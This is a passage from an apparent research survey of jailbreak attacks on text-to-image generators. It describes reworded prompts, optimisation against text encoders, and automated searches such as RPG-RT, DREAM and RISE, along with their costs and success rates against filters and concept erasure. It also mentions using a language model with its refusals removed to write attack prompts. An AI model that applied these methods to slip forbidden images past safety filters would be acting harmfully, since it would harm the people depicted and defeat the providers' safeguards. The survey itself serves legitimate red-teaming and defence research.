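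How the images were judged could matter most. Mustafa and colleagues mention existing safety checkers and "qualitative inspection", but they don't explain how they combined the two on the commercial systems or how many people looked at the images. Automatic judges can count far too many attacks as successes. In *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a program that searches for innocent-looking prompts. One automatic judge put its success rate on FLUX, an open-weight model, at 59%, but when three people checked a sample, a majority judged only 11% to be successes.

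Some of the requests may not break a service's rules at all. The paper's sample prompt for material substitution is for a kind of artwork that museums display. The sample for educational framing concerns an ordinary health topic, and the one for ambiguous action leads to a picture with an implied threat but no violence. But the sample for artistic reframing is more worrying because it uses a named person's body.

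Direct requests would have provided a useful control. If a service refused most direct requests but accepted most reworded ones, the rewording would clearly have made the difference. Mustafa and colleagues say that services typically block direct requests, but they give no rate. Average success across the five strategies ranged only from 58% on Qwen to 63% on Grok, although the four companies have different rules and filters. The researchers attribute this similarity to a weakness common to all four, but many of the prompts may simply have asked for images that all four companies permit.

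The study is decent evidence that people can often get borderline images from commercial services by rewording a request, but it doesn't show that a clearly forbidden image has a 50–74% chance of getting through.

### Skill, time and equipment

The equipment is a phone or computer with a browser. An attacker doesn't need a graphics card, a surrogate model or any code.

It is less certain how much skill the attacks require. In *Anyone Can Jailbreak*, Mustafa and colleagues argue that trial and error, small changes of wording and prompts shared online are enough. That is plausible, but they are AI researchers who designed the strategies themselves, and they didn't test whether beginners could do the same.

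The two crowdsourcing projects come closer to such a test. *Adversarial Nibbler* advertised mainly to academics and held hackathons at universities, so its volunteers were probably more technical than average. Even so, the median participant tried only seven prompts, and 41% of participants found at least one image they thought worth submitting. The students in Rastogi and colleagues' project had workshops on AI safety and regular feedback from supervisors, but they didn't need to know how the models worked. They also knew things about their own languages and religions that an AI specialist elsewhere would not.

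Many optimisation attacks produce strings of made-up words, which *Reason2Attack* (2025) notes are hard for people without AI expertise to construct. But anyone who can read a plain-language prompt can see roughly why it worked and adapt it to another scene.

None of these projects timed how long a person took to find a working prompt, but *Adversarial Nibbler* gives a rough idea of the number of tries. Participants entered about 12,100 different prompts and submitted about 1,240, or one in ten. One enthusiast made more than half of the attempts, so the ratio is weak evidence about a typical person. The search was also easier than on a real service, because each prompt went to several models at once and participants could submit an image from any of them. However, participants had to keep their prompts looking innocent, while a real attacker only has to get past the filter. If ten tries is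 about right, a person could find a working prompt in an evening, as the scoring example in the previous section assumed.

### What remains hard

Getting one specific image is harder than these success rates suggest, because Mustafa and colleagues counted any restricted content as a success, and the volunteers in *Adversarial Nibbler* could submit any harmful image they got.

Indirect wording makes it harder for attackers to get the exact image they want, because it changes the picture as well as the text. If an attacker substitutes one thing for another in the prompt, the model will usually draw the substitute. The result may be explicit enough for a classifier to flag but useless to someone who wants a convincing photograph of a real person. Framing the request as art creates the same problem for someone trying to fake a news picture.

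Reliability varies from prompt to prompt. On Stable Diffusion, material substitution worked for 52.6% of single images. If every try were independent and had that chance of success, about 95% of prompts would succeed at least once in four images, but only 72% did. So some prompts must work most of the time while others hardly ever do, and repeating a failed prompt helps less than the 95% figure suggests. The lifestyle strategy came closer to what independent tries would give, with a recomputed result of 46% against a predicted 51%. An attacker who has found a good prompt can probably use it several times, but a new scene may require a new search.

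Written text is even harder for an attacker to get right. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) points out that a picture of a harmful scene only has to resemble what the attacker had in mind, while a harmful message inside a picture has to be legible and correct, so a small distortion can ruin it. Image generators' poor spelling used to protect against forged notices and documents, but current systems can produce whole paragraphs of readable text.

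The output filter also remains an obstacle. In *Anyone Can Jailbreak*, Mustafa and colleagues report, without giving a number, that many prompts got past the first checks and failed only after the system had generated an image.

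## Optimisation attacks that use a model's internals

A person who rewords a request by hand has to guess how the generator will interpret each version. In an optimisation attack, a program instead scores how close a prompt comes to the forbidden picture and keeps changing the prompt to improve the score. The program usually calculates the score from a model's internals, so the attacker needs a copy of at least one relevant part, most often a text encoder.

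### How a prompt becomes numbers

A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. A neural network then adjusts each list to account for the surrounding words. The image model receives only these numbers. It starts from random noise and removes it in steps, using the numbers at each step to determine what the picture should contain.

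Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 use the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions and then released. The encoder turns descriptions of similar pictures into similar lists of numbers. But a string of fragments that means nothing to a person can also produce numbers close to those of an explicit description, and the image model may then generate much the same scene. *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (2023), which introduced QF-Attack, attributes Stable Diffusion's vulnerability to this lack of robustness in the encoder.

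### The objective

In general terms, the attacker looks for a prompt *p* that solves this problem:

minimise *D*(*f*(*p*), *t*), subject to *s*(*p*) < *τ*

Here *f*(*p*) is either the encoding of the prompt *p* or the image it produces, *t* is the encoding or image the attacker wants, and *D* measures the distance between them. The filter gives the prompt a score *s*(*p*) and blocks it if the score reaches the threshold *τ*. If the score didn't have to stay below *τ*, the attacker could submit the forbidden request itself, which has a distance of zero.

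Attackers rarely know a company's filter score. Most of the attacks below replace it with a list of banned words or leave it out, which explains many of their failures.

### Why words are awkward for gradients

Gradients work well for pixels, which can get slightly brighter or darker, but tokens can't be changed by small amounts. Following the gradient usually leads to a set of numbers that doesn't match any token. Trying every prompt is also impossible, because CLIP's vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens allows roughly 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens.

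Relaxation gets around this by first letting the program adjust the numbers without restricting them to those of real tokens. The program then replaces each list of numbers with that of the nearest real token. This rounding can undo much of the improvement, so some methods round after every step.

A token search uses only real tokens. It uses gradients to shortlist promising replacements, calculates the exact score for a sample of them and keeps the best. A genetic algorithm repeatedly combines and randomly alters the best prompts found so far, so it doesn't need gradients.

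*Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) compared a genetic algorithm with PeZ, a relaxation method. On ordinary Stable Diffusion, both succeeded for 94% of nudity prompts, but for violence the genetic algorithm reached 96% and PeZ only 65%. PeZ did better against a few of the defences tested. The ability to run the encoder many thousands of times evidently matters more than gradients.

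### Four attacks from 2023

QF-Attack adds five characters to a prompt, either to push the prompt's encoding away from the original or to remove one chosen element from the picture. It needs only the CLIP text encoder, and has gradient, greedy and genetic versions. Its designers wanted to disrupt images, and later researchers adapted it to produce forbidden ones, so its poor results in their comparisons are unsurprising. On a model trained to forget nudity, Hsu and colleagues found that it succeeded for 6% of prompts, compared with 13% for the unmodified prompts.

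Ring-A-Bell, an attack by Hsu and colleagues, first computes a direction *c* that represents nudity or violence. The researchers took pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they contained the concept, subtracted one encoding from the other, and averaged the differences. The attack then adds a multiple of *c* to the encoding of an existing prompt *p*₀, giving a target encoding *t* = *f*(*p*₀) + *ηc*, where *η* sets the strength. A genetic algorithm searches for real tokens whose encoding is close to *t*, without using gradients or calling the target model.

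Ring-A-Bell worked well on models with built-in protection. At its strongest setting, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which steers generation away from listed concepts, produced nudity for 2% of the original prompts and 42% of Ring-A-Bell's. Adding Stable Diffusion's output filter cut the 42% to 7%. The filter made little difference for violence, which it wasn't mainly built to catch.

Commercial services were harder to attack. Midjourney, DALL·E 2 and the video company Runway's Gen-2 blocked nearly all the nudity prompts until the researchers edited them by hand. The researchers give no success rate for these services, but report that their edits to the nudity prompts averaged 37 tokens on Midjourney and 45 on DALL·E 2. The optimised prompts were only 16 tokens long, so people apparently wrote most of the final text. The optimised part may still have mattered, since in one DALL·E 2 example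 the same edits failed all five times without it.

UnlearnDiffAtk is aimed at models whose developers claim to have erased a concept. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *To Generate or Not?*, assume that the attacker has the erased model's full weights and a picture of the forbidden content, which can come from the internet. The attack adds random noise to the picture and asks the model to predict that noise, given a prompt. The prediction is more accurate when the prompt describes the picture well. The attack therefore minimises

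the average of ‖*ε* − *ε̂*(*x*, *p*)‖²,

where *x* is the noisy picture, *ε* is the noise and *ε̂* is the model's prediction. It uses the erased model's gradients to choose three to five tokens, rounding to real tokens as it goes, and puts them in front of the original prompt. The same model both draws the picture and scores the prompt. P4D, a rival attack from the same year, also needs a copy of the model from before the erasure, because it tries to make the two models' predictions match.

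*MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to the general objective. The attack starts from random letters and searches for a prompt whose encoding matches that of a forbidden request, while excluding a list of sensitive words. At each step, it uses the encoder's gradients to shortlist replacements for every position in the prompt, then tests 512 combinations. Over 500 steps, it tests 256,000 candidate prompts without having to send any to the target.

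On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 83% of the finished prompts produced at least one explicit image out of four. The rate for QF-Attack, recomputed from the paper's columns, was 25% to 37% depending on the version; the printed averages are four to eight points too low. But the prompt filter in this test used the same word list that the attack had to avoid, so the prompts were almost certain to pass it. The result mainly shows that matching the encoding reproduces the picture.

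The test on Midjourney is better evidence of practicality. Yang and colleagues wrote ten prompts for each of 30 forbidden requests, and for 83% of the requests at least one of the ten worked. Their breakdown by subject implies that only about 32% of the 300 prompts worked, even though a prompt needed just one of its four images to succeed. For sexual content, two of 50 prompts worked (4%).

Some of the successes weren't jailbreaks, because Midjourney then had no apparent filter for pictures of well-known people. The attack made those pictures harder to get. It avoided people's names, so a prompt meant to show Joe Biden often produced a picture of Barack Obama.

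MMA-Diffusion also includes an attack on photo editing that adds faint noise to an uploaded picture until Stable Diffusion's output filter passes the edited version. *Mirage* (2026) points out that this assumes the attacker knows the filter's internals.

### PLA and estimated gradients

PLA, the 2025 method by Lyu and colleagues, computes its score from the target's images. It trains a small network whose output guides a language model, either BERT or T5, in writing the prompt, rather than adjusting tokens directly. PLA compares the target's image with an undefended generator's image, as described earlier, and with the text of the forbidden request. CLIP measures both differences, and PLA tries to reduce their total.

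PLA estimates gradients from pairs of the target's images. If the safeguards block both images, it continues in the direction of its previous step. If this happens at the start, it replaces the blank images with random noise, which presumably sends the search in a roughly random direction. With these additions, PLA succeeded for 95% of nudity prompts on SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, compared with 58% for standard gradient estimation.

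The table compares what the five attacks need. The success rates come from Lyu and colleagues' tests on SDXL with nudity prompts and are averaged across three image classifiers. The researchers treated SDXL as a black box, so they presumably generated UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts using another model.

| Attack | What it optimises | Gradients | Needs from the target | Success within four images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
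| QF-Attack | Change in the prompt's encoding | The text encoder's, or none | Nothing | 12 |
| Ring-A-Bell | Closeness to an encoding with the concept added | None | Nothing | 28 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Prediction of noise added to a forbidden picture | The erased model's | Full weights | 65 |
| MMA-Diffusion (text attack) | Closeness to a forbidden prompt's encoding, with some words banned | The text encoder's | Nothing during the search | 73 |
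| PLA | Similarity of the target's image to the forbidden request and picture | Estimated from the target's images | Repeated images | 87–91 |

The ranking is less clear on DALL·E 3. For violence, Ring-A-Bell reached 51%, about the same as the better of PLA's two versions. Cao and colleagues reported below 1% for Ring-A-Bell on the same service. The prompts and judges differed, but a gap that large is a reason not to rely on either number. Lyu and colleagues' rates also can't be simple averages of six people's verdicts on 20 prompts, because none of the rates corresponds to a whole number out of 120.

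### Why a surrogate can stand in for the target

Two systems that use the same text encoder encode a prompt identically. An attacker can therefore search for adversarial prompts on a downloaded copy of the encoder and know exactly what encoding the target's image model will receive. Safe Latent Diffusion uses the same encoder as Stable Diffusion 1.5, and MMA-Diffusion's prompts succeeded on it 77% of the time, not much less often than on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

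Access to a similar encoder may also be enough. Yang and colleagues suggest that encoders with different designs learn similar representations because they train on similar data. Their evidence is that the same prompts succeeded 74% of the time on SDXL. But SDXL keeps the older CLIP encoder, which is part of what the attack was optimised against, alongside a larger one, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar encoders than it seems.

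Newer open models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX add a T5 encoder, which was trained on text alone. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoPrompt* that the older attacks haven't been adapted to these designs. An attacker could still run a search on any public encoder. If a company keeps its encoder secret, the attacker has to use a public one and hope it is similar enough.

### What weakens these attacks

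Even if the attacker optimises a prompt against the right encoder, the prompt has to reach that encoder intact. Systems that rewrite prompts, such as DALL·E 3, give the image model different tokens from those the attacker chose. A rewriter that preserves the meaning of a readable request may discard a meaningless string.

Yang and colleagues tested a mild version of this defence by having GPT-3.5 remove symbols and words that weren't in a dictionary. They report that 87% of the prompts still worked. But they instructed the model to keep every intelligible word, including suggestive ones. The test shows that the attack doesn't depend on odd symbols, but it is poor evidence of whether the attack would work against a system that rewrites the whole sentence.

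A filter can also detect unreadable prompts by their perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a piece of text and is usually high for gibberish. Liu and colleagues found an average of about 11,600 for Ring-A-Bell's prompts and 2,800 for UnlearnDiffAtk's, which keep the original sentence and add only a few tokens. Their own attack, which uses a language model to write readable text, averaged 167. A filter could block the prompts with the highest scores, but a strict threshold would probably also block some ordinary prompts, because many users write theirs as lists of keywords.

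A plain word list can stop Ring-A-Bell, because the attack's objective favours explicit words and its search doesn't exclude them. When Liu and colleagues added such a list to four protected models, Ring-A-Bell's success rate for nudity was between 0.5% and 2.5%. They had also excluded prompts that worked without an attack, which made their test harder than Hsu and colleagues'. Banning those words during the search, as MMA-Diffusion does, solves this problem but doesn't help against a filter that assesses meaning or readability.

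### Time, equipment and expertise

These attacks can run on fairly ordinary hardware. Yang and colleagues used one RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card with 24 GB of memory, and needed about 380 seconds per prompt. At that rate, the 300 prompts they tested on commercial services would have taken around 32 hours. The method's default of 1,000 steps would roughly double the time.

Hsu and colleagues don't report the hardware or running time for Ring-A-Bell. Liu and colleagues later measured 27.5 hours for it, 33 hours for UnlearnDiffAtk and 76.5 hours for P4D, but they don't name the graphics card. Their nudity tests used 200 prompts for each defence, so if each time covers one full set, the averages are about 8, 10 and 23 minutes per prompt. Lyu and colleagues don't report PLA's hardware, running time or number of calls to the target model in their main text, although the calls could well be the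 attack's biggest cost on a commercial service.

None of the papers measures how much expertise an attacker needs. Designing these methods takes a specialist, but Ring-A-Bell, UnlearnDiffAtk, MMA-Diffusion and PLA all have public code. Someone who can install research software and owns a suitable gaming computer could probably run the attacks on the older models they were written for. Adapting the code to a new encoder would take more skill. Ring-A-Bell's results on commercial services also depended on skilled manual editing of the prompts.

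### Testing whether a concept is really gone

These attacks are most useful for testing open models, especially when a developer claims to have erased a concept. The tester has the weights, and there may be no prompt filter. Testing only with ordinary prompts can make the erasure look much more effective than it is. With Safe Latent Diffusion at its strongest setting, ordinary prompts had a 2% success rate at producing nudity, but three configurations of Ring-A-Bell together succeeded for 58% of the prompts. The method also works on harmless concepts. Hsu and colleagues used it to bring back cars and the style of Van Gogh in models that were supposed to have erased them.

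An attack's objective has to suit the test. SneakyPrompt, an automated search, stops when an image passes the filter and is close enough to the request. A model with a concept erased often draws something harmless, which passes the filter, so the search can stop without having recovered the concept. Hsu and colleagues think this is why SneakyPrompt succeeded only 3% of the time on the same Safe Latent Diffusion model. UnlearnDiffAtk avoids the problem because it compares each prompt with a picture of the forbidden content.

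Defences have improved in response. In Liu and colleagues' tests, UnlearnDiffAtk had a 3% success rate for nudity against AdvUnlearn, a newer method that retrains the text encoder, compared with 52% against Safe Latent Diffusion. For violence, it still succeeded 35% of the time against AdvUnlearn.

A low attack success rate also doesn't prove that the model has lost the concept. *TINA*, a paper on text-free attacks against models with erased concepts, argues that erasure mostly cuts the connection between words and images and leaves the visual knowledge in place. If so, an attack that searches only for prompts could fail even though the model can still produce the image in another way.

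## Automated search through the public interface

An automated search tests its prompts on the target itself, whereas most optimisation attacks search on the attacker's own computer and send the target only the finished prompts. A program sends a request, examines the picture or refusal that comes back, and uses the result to write a better request. The search needs no weights or gradients, so in principle anyone who can send requests automatically could run one against a commercial service.

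### The search loop

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DREAM*, reduce most earlier methods to a single loop. The program takes a seed prompt *x*₀, sends it to the target *G* and gives the resulting picture a score *S*. If the score is below a threshold *τ*, an update rule produces the next prompt:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Update(*x*ₜ, *S*(*G*(*x*ₜ)))

The loop ends when the score reaches *τ* or the program hits its call limit. Methods differ mainly in the update rule and the score, which usually comes from an automatic judge that the attacker runs.

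Refusals make the search difficult. A picture close to what the attacker wants gets a middling score, which indicates progress, but a refusal usually scores zero whether the prompt nearly worked or was hopeless.

In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) sent prompts to FLUX.2, an open-weight model, protected by OpenAI's moderation tool. With the tool on a lenient setting, 1,444 calls produced 51 pictures that their judge counted as violations, while 1,550 calls on a strict setting produced three. At the strict setting's rate, a search that stops after 60 calls would produce no violations in about 89% of runs and would have almost nothing to learn from.

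Li and colleagues also point out that most of these programs start from scratch for each picture and keep only the final prompt, so they can repeat the same mistakes hundreds of times. Newer methods reuse what they have learnt on later pictures, storing it either in the weights of a trained model or in written instructions.

### Searching over words

SneakyPrompt, from 2023, is the standard early example. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to choose substitutes for words that trigger a filter. When Cao and colleagues ran it with a limit of 60 calls, it needed about 50 per prompt.

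*Token-Level Constraint Boundary Search for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TCBS-Attack, a more elaborate word-level search designed for a target with both a prompt filter and an output filter. Each filter has a cutoff, and a prompt that narrowly fails may need only a small change to pass, so TCBS-Attack searches more heavily around such prompts.

It looks for the prompt whose picture is closest to the one the attacker wants, provided that the prompt passes the prompt filter and that *v*(*p*) = 0, where

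*v*(*p*) = Σᵢ max(*s*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ, 0), for *i* = 1 to 17.

Here *v*(*p*) measures how far the picture exceeds the limits of Stable Diffusion's output filter. The filter compares each picture with 17 unsafe concepts and blocks it if its similarity *s*ᵢ to any concept is above that concept's threshold *t*ᵢ. A picture passes if *v* is zero, and a small positive value means it narrowly failed.

The program first identifies which words trigger the prompt filter. It creates ten variants of the prompt by replacing those words with related ones, and occasionally changes other words too. In each round it alters all ten variants, then makes a second change to any that nearly succeed.

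The program chooses the survivors by comparing variants in random pairs. A variant whose picture passes the output filter beats one whose picture fails. If they tie, the variant that passes the prompt filter wins. If they still tie, the variant whose picture is closer to the target wins or, when both pictures fail the output filter, the variant with the smaller *v*. The search runs for up to 50 rounds and used an average of 532 calls per prompt.

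The headline result is a 52.5% success rate within four images on Stable Diffusion 1.4, measured with the weaker of two prompt filters and the more lenient of two automatic judges. With the same filter, the stricter judge gave 31.0%. With the stronger filter, the two judges gave 29.5% and 17.5%.

As a baseline, Liu and colleagues also tested 200 prompts from I2P, the public collection, without any search. Against the weaker filter, these succeeded 40.0% of the time according to the generous judge and 29.0% according to the strict one. The strict judge's figure was two percentage points higher with search, which took more than 500 calls per prompt. Against the stronger filter the gain was larger, from 8.0% to 17.5%. The comparison is rough because the two sets of prompts asked for different scenes, but it suggests that searching is worthwhile mainly when a filter stops most ordinary prompts.

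Liu and colleagues describe TCBS-Attack as black-box, but a commercial service doesn't show its customers the value of *v*. In their tests against the stronger prompt filter, ignoring the output filter's feedback during the search cut the success rate from 29.5% to 23.5%, while ignoring the prompt filter's feedback cut it to 13.5%. An attacker who sees only refusals might therefore keep much of the benefit, although the experiment still used the prompt filter's score to find the objectionable words.

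The paper reports 73% success on DALL·E 3, but the researchers appear to have reused prompts optimised against Stable Diffusion instead of searching on DALL·E 3. The test used only 30 prompts, two older attacks did equally well, and the ready-made prompts reached 60%. The result is poor evidence that the search would work through a public interface.

### Searching over phrasing

Other methods use a language model to rephrase the whole request. *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) automates the substitution that people use in plain-language attacks. Its method, PGJ, has GPT-4 find the unsafe words in a prompt and replace them with descriptions of harmless things that look similar. Metaphor-based attacks describe the scene figuratively instead.

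PGJ doesn't query the target while writing a prompt, so it lacks the feedback that defines a search and can't adapt if a service refuses the result. It is quick and produces readable text, but it depends on the company that runs the language model. When Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to reproduce PGJ, GPT-4 refused to do the rewriting, and they had to use a model without safety training.

Huang and colleagues tested five commercial systems and one open model with 1,000 prompts written by GPT-4. They counted an attack as successful if it got past the detector, a weaker requirement than producing a forbidden picture. They focused on prompt filters because they consider image filters easier to evade. In the *Adversarial Nibbler* contest, however, image classifiers missed far less than text classifiers did.

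FLIRT adds the missing feedback. It ranks earlier prompts by their results and shows the best ones to a language model as examples. This requires many calls, and Cao and colleagues measured about 1,000 per prompt.

### Training a model to write prompts

Attackers can also fine-tune a language model using the target's responses. Jiang and colleagues do this in PromptTune, as do Cao and colleagues in RPG-RT, which they used against DALL·E 3.

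RPG-RT sorts the target's responses into refusals, harmless pictures and forbidden pictures. It then compares prompts in pairs, ranking one that produced a forbidden picture above one that didn't. It does not rank a harmless picture above a refusal, because the refused prompt might have produced a forbidden picture and so may be closer to what the attacker wants.

When two prompts both produced forbidden pictures, or both produced harmless ones, a separate scoring model ranks them. Its score is the harmfulness of the picture plus a weighted measure of how well the rest of the scene matches the request. Ordinary image similarity does not separate the two, because two beach scenes look alike even if only one is explicit. Removing the part of the training that teaches the scoring model to recognise harm reduced success against Stable Diffusion's built-in filter from 43% to 25%. RPG-RT then adjusts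 the language model to make the preferred prompts more likely, and repeats the process.

Training RPG-RT on 30 prompts took 9,000 target calls and about 24 hours. After that, the model could write a new prompt in about two seconds without calling the target. RPG-RT starts to save calls after 180 prompts compared with SneakyPrompt, which uses 50 calls per prompt, and after nine compared with FLIRT, which uses 1,000. Someone who wants a single picture would have little reason to train such a model, but a group that wants hundreds might.

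FGPI also trains a prompt writer. A vision-language model comments on each result to guide the next rewrite, and the successful attempts become training data. Kharlapenko and colleagues cite a reported success rate of 85.71% on DALL·E 3. GenBreak (2025) does much of its training against a surrogate generator.

These methods depend on the prompts they start from. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that RPG-RT's prompts from the same seed had an average similarity of 0.81, where identical prompts score 1. Most of the successful prompts repeated or slightly rearranged parts of prompts that people had written. If a company blocks the original prompts, a model that has learnt to write close variants of them may become much less useful.

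### Learning a distribution of prompts

DREAM, the method by Li and colleagues, tries to learn the whole range of prompts that work on a target instead of improving them one at a time. It trains a language model with weights *θ* to minimise the average, over the prompts *x* that it writes, of

*E*(*x*) + *λD*(*x*) + (1/*β*) log *p*_θ(*x*).

*E* is low when the target's picture matches a description of the forbidden content. *D* is high when the prompts resemble one another. The last term is high when the model assigns high probability to only a few prompts, so minimising it encourages variety. The constants *λ* and *β* set the balance between the terms.

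The search needs the two terms for variety because a program that optimises only for success tends to find one trick and repeat it. On a model from which developers had tried to erase sexual content, training without *D* gave a success rate of 91%, but the prompts had an average similarity of 0.70. Adding *D* lowered the success rate to 76% and the similarity to 0.58. A developer looking for gaps in a filter would probably prefer the more varied prompts, while an attacker who needs one working trick would prefer the higher success rate.

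DREAM can't calculate gradients through a target it doesn't control, so it estimates them much as PLA does, by comparing the results of small opposite changes to the language model's weights. These comparisons are noisy, so DREAM averages several of them in the early steps and later combines new estimates with old ones. With equal training time, the standard version of this technique reached 48%, and DREAM's version reached 76%.

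Training took about 12 hours on A100 data-centre graphics cards, and the model then produced more than 1,000 working prompts in about five minutes. The settings imply roughly 340 comparisons during training, each using two batches of 32 prompts. At one picture per prompt, that is about 22,000 calls to the target generator.

Li and colleagues designed DREAM for companies testing their own systems, which can make that many calls without risking a ban. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 92% of its prompts for sexual content produced a forbidden picture within three images. On five models with concepts erased, the figure ranged from 72% to 91%.

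JANUS (2026) also optimises a distribution of prompts, starting from a pool of seeds. Its developers had not released their code or seeds when Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to reproduce it, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the seeds contribute.

### RISE: searching for strategies

RISE, published by Kharlapenko and colleagues in September 2026, searches for strategies, each a set of plain-language instructions that a language model follows to turn a one-sentence scene description into a prompt. The description is separate from the strategy, so the same strategy can produce prompts for many different pictures.

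In RISE, the same language model revises the strategies and follows them to write prompts. Most commercial language models would refuse both tasks. RISE uses a public copy of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with its refusals removed. Kharlapenko and colleagues did not train it further.

They ran it on four H200s, data-centre cards with 141 GB of memory each, which is probably more than the method needs. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 64 GB at the usual 16 bits per parameter, so one card could hold it. DeepSeek and Gemma models that rarely refuse worked nearly as well as the modified Qwen model, with success rates of 2.8% to 3.3% on a strict local test, compared with Qwen's 3.67%.

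In the discovery stage, RISE runs 16 searches side by side. Each keeps its own archive of strategies and repeatedly picks one to revise. The chance of picking a strategy is proportional to

*w* = *σ*(10(*F* − *m*)) / (1 + *n*),

where *F* is its score, *m* is the median score, *n* is the number of times RISE has already revised it, and *σ* is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A new strategy that scores 0.2 above the median has a weight of about 0.88. After three revisions this falls to 0.22, below the 0.5 of an untried strategy at the median. The formula favours good strategies without letting one of them take over.

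RISE first tests each new strategy on one prompt per scene, with three pictures per prompt. It drops any strategy that does clearly worse than the one it came from and tests the rest more fully. The separate searches occasionally exchange strategies, and all have access to shared notes on what has worked and failed.

RISE scores a strategy by its three best prompts. Suppose two strategies each produce 15 prompts. In the first, three prompts score 0.9 and twelve score zero, while in the second, all 15 score 0.3. The second has the higher average, 0.3 compared with 0.18, but none of its prompts gets close to producing a forbidden picture. RISE ranks the first higher. Almost every prompt fails against a strict filter, so an average would mostly reward strategies that avoid refusals by producing tame pictures.

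The exploitation stage begins when further revisions stop helping. RISE freezes the five best strategies and uses them to write new prompts. It divides the remaining calls with a standard rule called UCB1, which picks the strategy with the highest value of

average score + √(2 ln *N* / *n*ᵢ),

where *N* is the total number of trials so far and *n*ᵢ is the number for that strategy. The second term is large for strategies that have had few trials, so RISE keeps checking them while spending most of its calls on whichever is working best.

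On the three main commercial services, the share of prompts that people confirmed as successful was 1.7 to 2.6 times as high in the exploitation stage as in the discovery stage. Some of that increase may come from easier scenes, because during exploitation a language model can suggest new scenes based on which earlier ones scored well. That suits a tester looking for any failure, but an attacker who wants a particular picture can't change the scene so freely.

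### Which parts of RISE matter

Kharlapenko and colleagues removed or changed parts of RISE and tested the modified versions on FLUX.2 with the strict filter setting. An automatic judge scored three pictures per prompt, and a prompt counted as successful if at least one of its pictures did.

| Change | Success after the change (%) | Success without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge strategies by the average of all prompts instead of the best five | 0.92 | 2.87 |
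| Judge them by the best three instead of the best five | 2.4 | 2.87 |
| Give the prompt writer the definition of a violation but no scenes | 0.20 | 2.87 |
| Stop the separate searches from exchanging strategies | 0.56 | 2.87 |
| Update the shared notes every three steps instead of seven | 2.06 | 2.87 |
| Revise individual prompts instead of strategies | 0.9 | 3.67 |
| Start from a minimal instruction and remove the guidance on revising it | 0.3 | 3.67 |

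The small differences in the table mean little, because the complete method scored 2.87% in one batch of tests, 3.67% in another and an average of 4.75% over three separate runs. The three- and fourfold drops are more convincing, but they also rest on few successes. A run of 2,500 calls tests about 833 prompts, so 3.67% is about 31 successful prompts and 0.9% is seven or eight.

Searching over strategies instead of prompts appears to help for two reasons. A prompt's score comes from three pictures, so it depends heavily on luck, while a strategy's score draws on many prompts and scenes. Searching over strategies also produces more varied text, because both the strategy and the prompts written from it can change. When the researchers revised prompts directly, variety fell by about half.

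RISE automates the search, but it still starts from human knowledge of how such attacks work. People wrote its starting strategy and the guidance for revising it, and the last row of the table shows that RISE almost stopped working without these inputs. This weakens the claim by Kharlapenko and colleagues that people supply only the definition of a violation and three to five scenes.

Training the prompt writer did not clearly help. The public model scored 3.4% and 4.0% after two kinds of training on RISE's results, compared with 4.6% and 5.6% in two untrained runs. A private model improved from 3.9% to 6.8% on the local test, but did not improve on DALL·E 3. Written strategies may therefore be a better way to store the search's findings, at least with this amount of data.

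### Expensive to find, cheap to reuse

The table compares the main methods. "Preparation" means work an attacker does once, and the next column gives the number of calls needed to write each further prompt, excluding calls to try it. The success rates use different targets and definitions, so they can't be used to rank the methods. When Kharlapenko and colleagues rescored several of these attacks more strictly, most of the reported success disappeared.

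| Method | What it searches over | Access and feedback | Preparation | Calls per further prompt | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | Words | Pictures and refusals | None | About 50 | 100% on a protected Stable Diffusion model |
| TCBS-Attack | Words | Pictures, both filters' decisions and scores | None | 532 | 52.5% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| PGJ | Phrasing | None | None | 0 | 100% on SDXL |
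| PromptTune, trained version | Weights of a prompt writer | Results of test prompts | About 132,000 calls | 0 | 71% of prompts past a text classifier |
| RPG-RT | Weights of a prompt writer | Pictures and refusals | 9,000 calls for 30 prompts; 24 hours | 0 | 31% on DALL·E 3 |
| FGPI | Weights of a prompt writer | Comments on pictures | About 1,400 calls in a later imitation | Varies | 86% on DALL·E 3 |
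| DREAM | A distribution of prompts | Pictures and refusals | About 22,000 calls (estimated); 12 hours | 0 | 92% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| RISE | Strategies | Pictures and refusals | 2,500 calls | 3 per prompt tested | Up to 13% on commercial services |

Preparing these attacks can take thousands of calls and a server, but the resulting prompt is often an ordinary sentence. In Cao and colleagues' tests on nudity, RPG-RT's prompts had an average perplexity between 7 and 91, depending on the target, far below Ring-A-Bell's. A filter that blocks gibberish does little against such prompts. When Li and colleagues added one to Stable Diffusion, it stopped all of MMA-Diffusion's prompts, but 90% of DREAM's still worked.

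Someone who receives a finished prompt can use it without a server and may not know that a program wrote it. To the company, the request looks the same as a plain-language attack written by a person. An evaluation that classes attacks by how researchers found them would rate the same prompt as more resource-intensive if a program wrote it than if a person did.

The company under attack may not be able to see the most demanding stage. Li and colleagues trained DREAM against filters on their own computers, then tried 50 of its prompts on each of four commercial platforms. Human raters judged that 32% succeeded on DALL·E 3 and 36% on Midjourney. The platforms could have monitored only those final requests. RISE's discovery stage is easier to detect because it sends 2,500 calls to the service itself, most of which fail. A single account might well be banned before the stage is finished.

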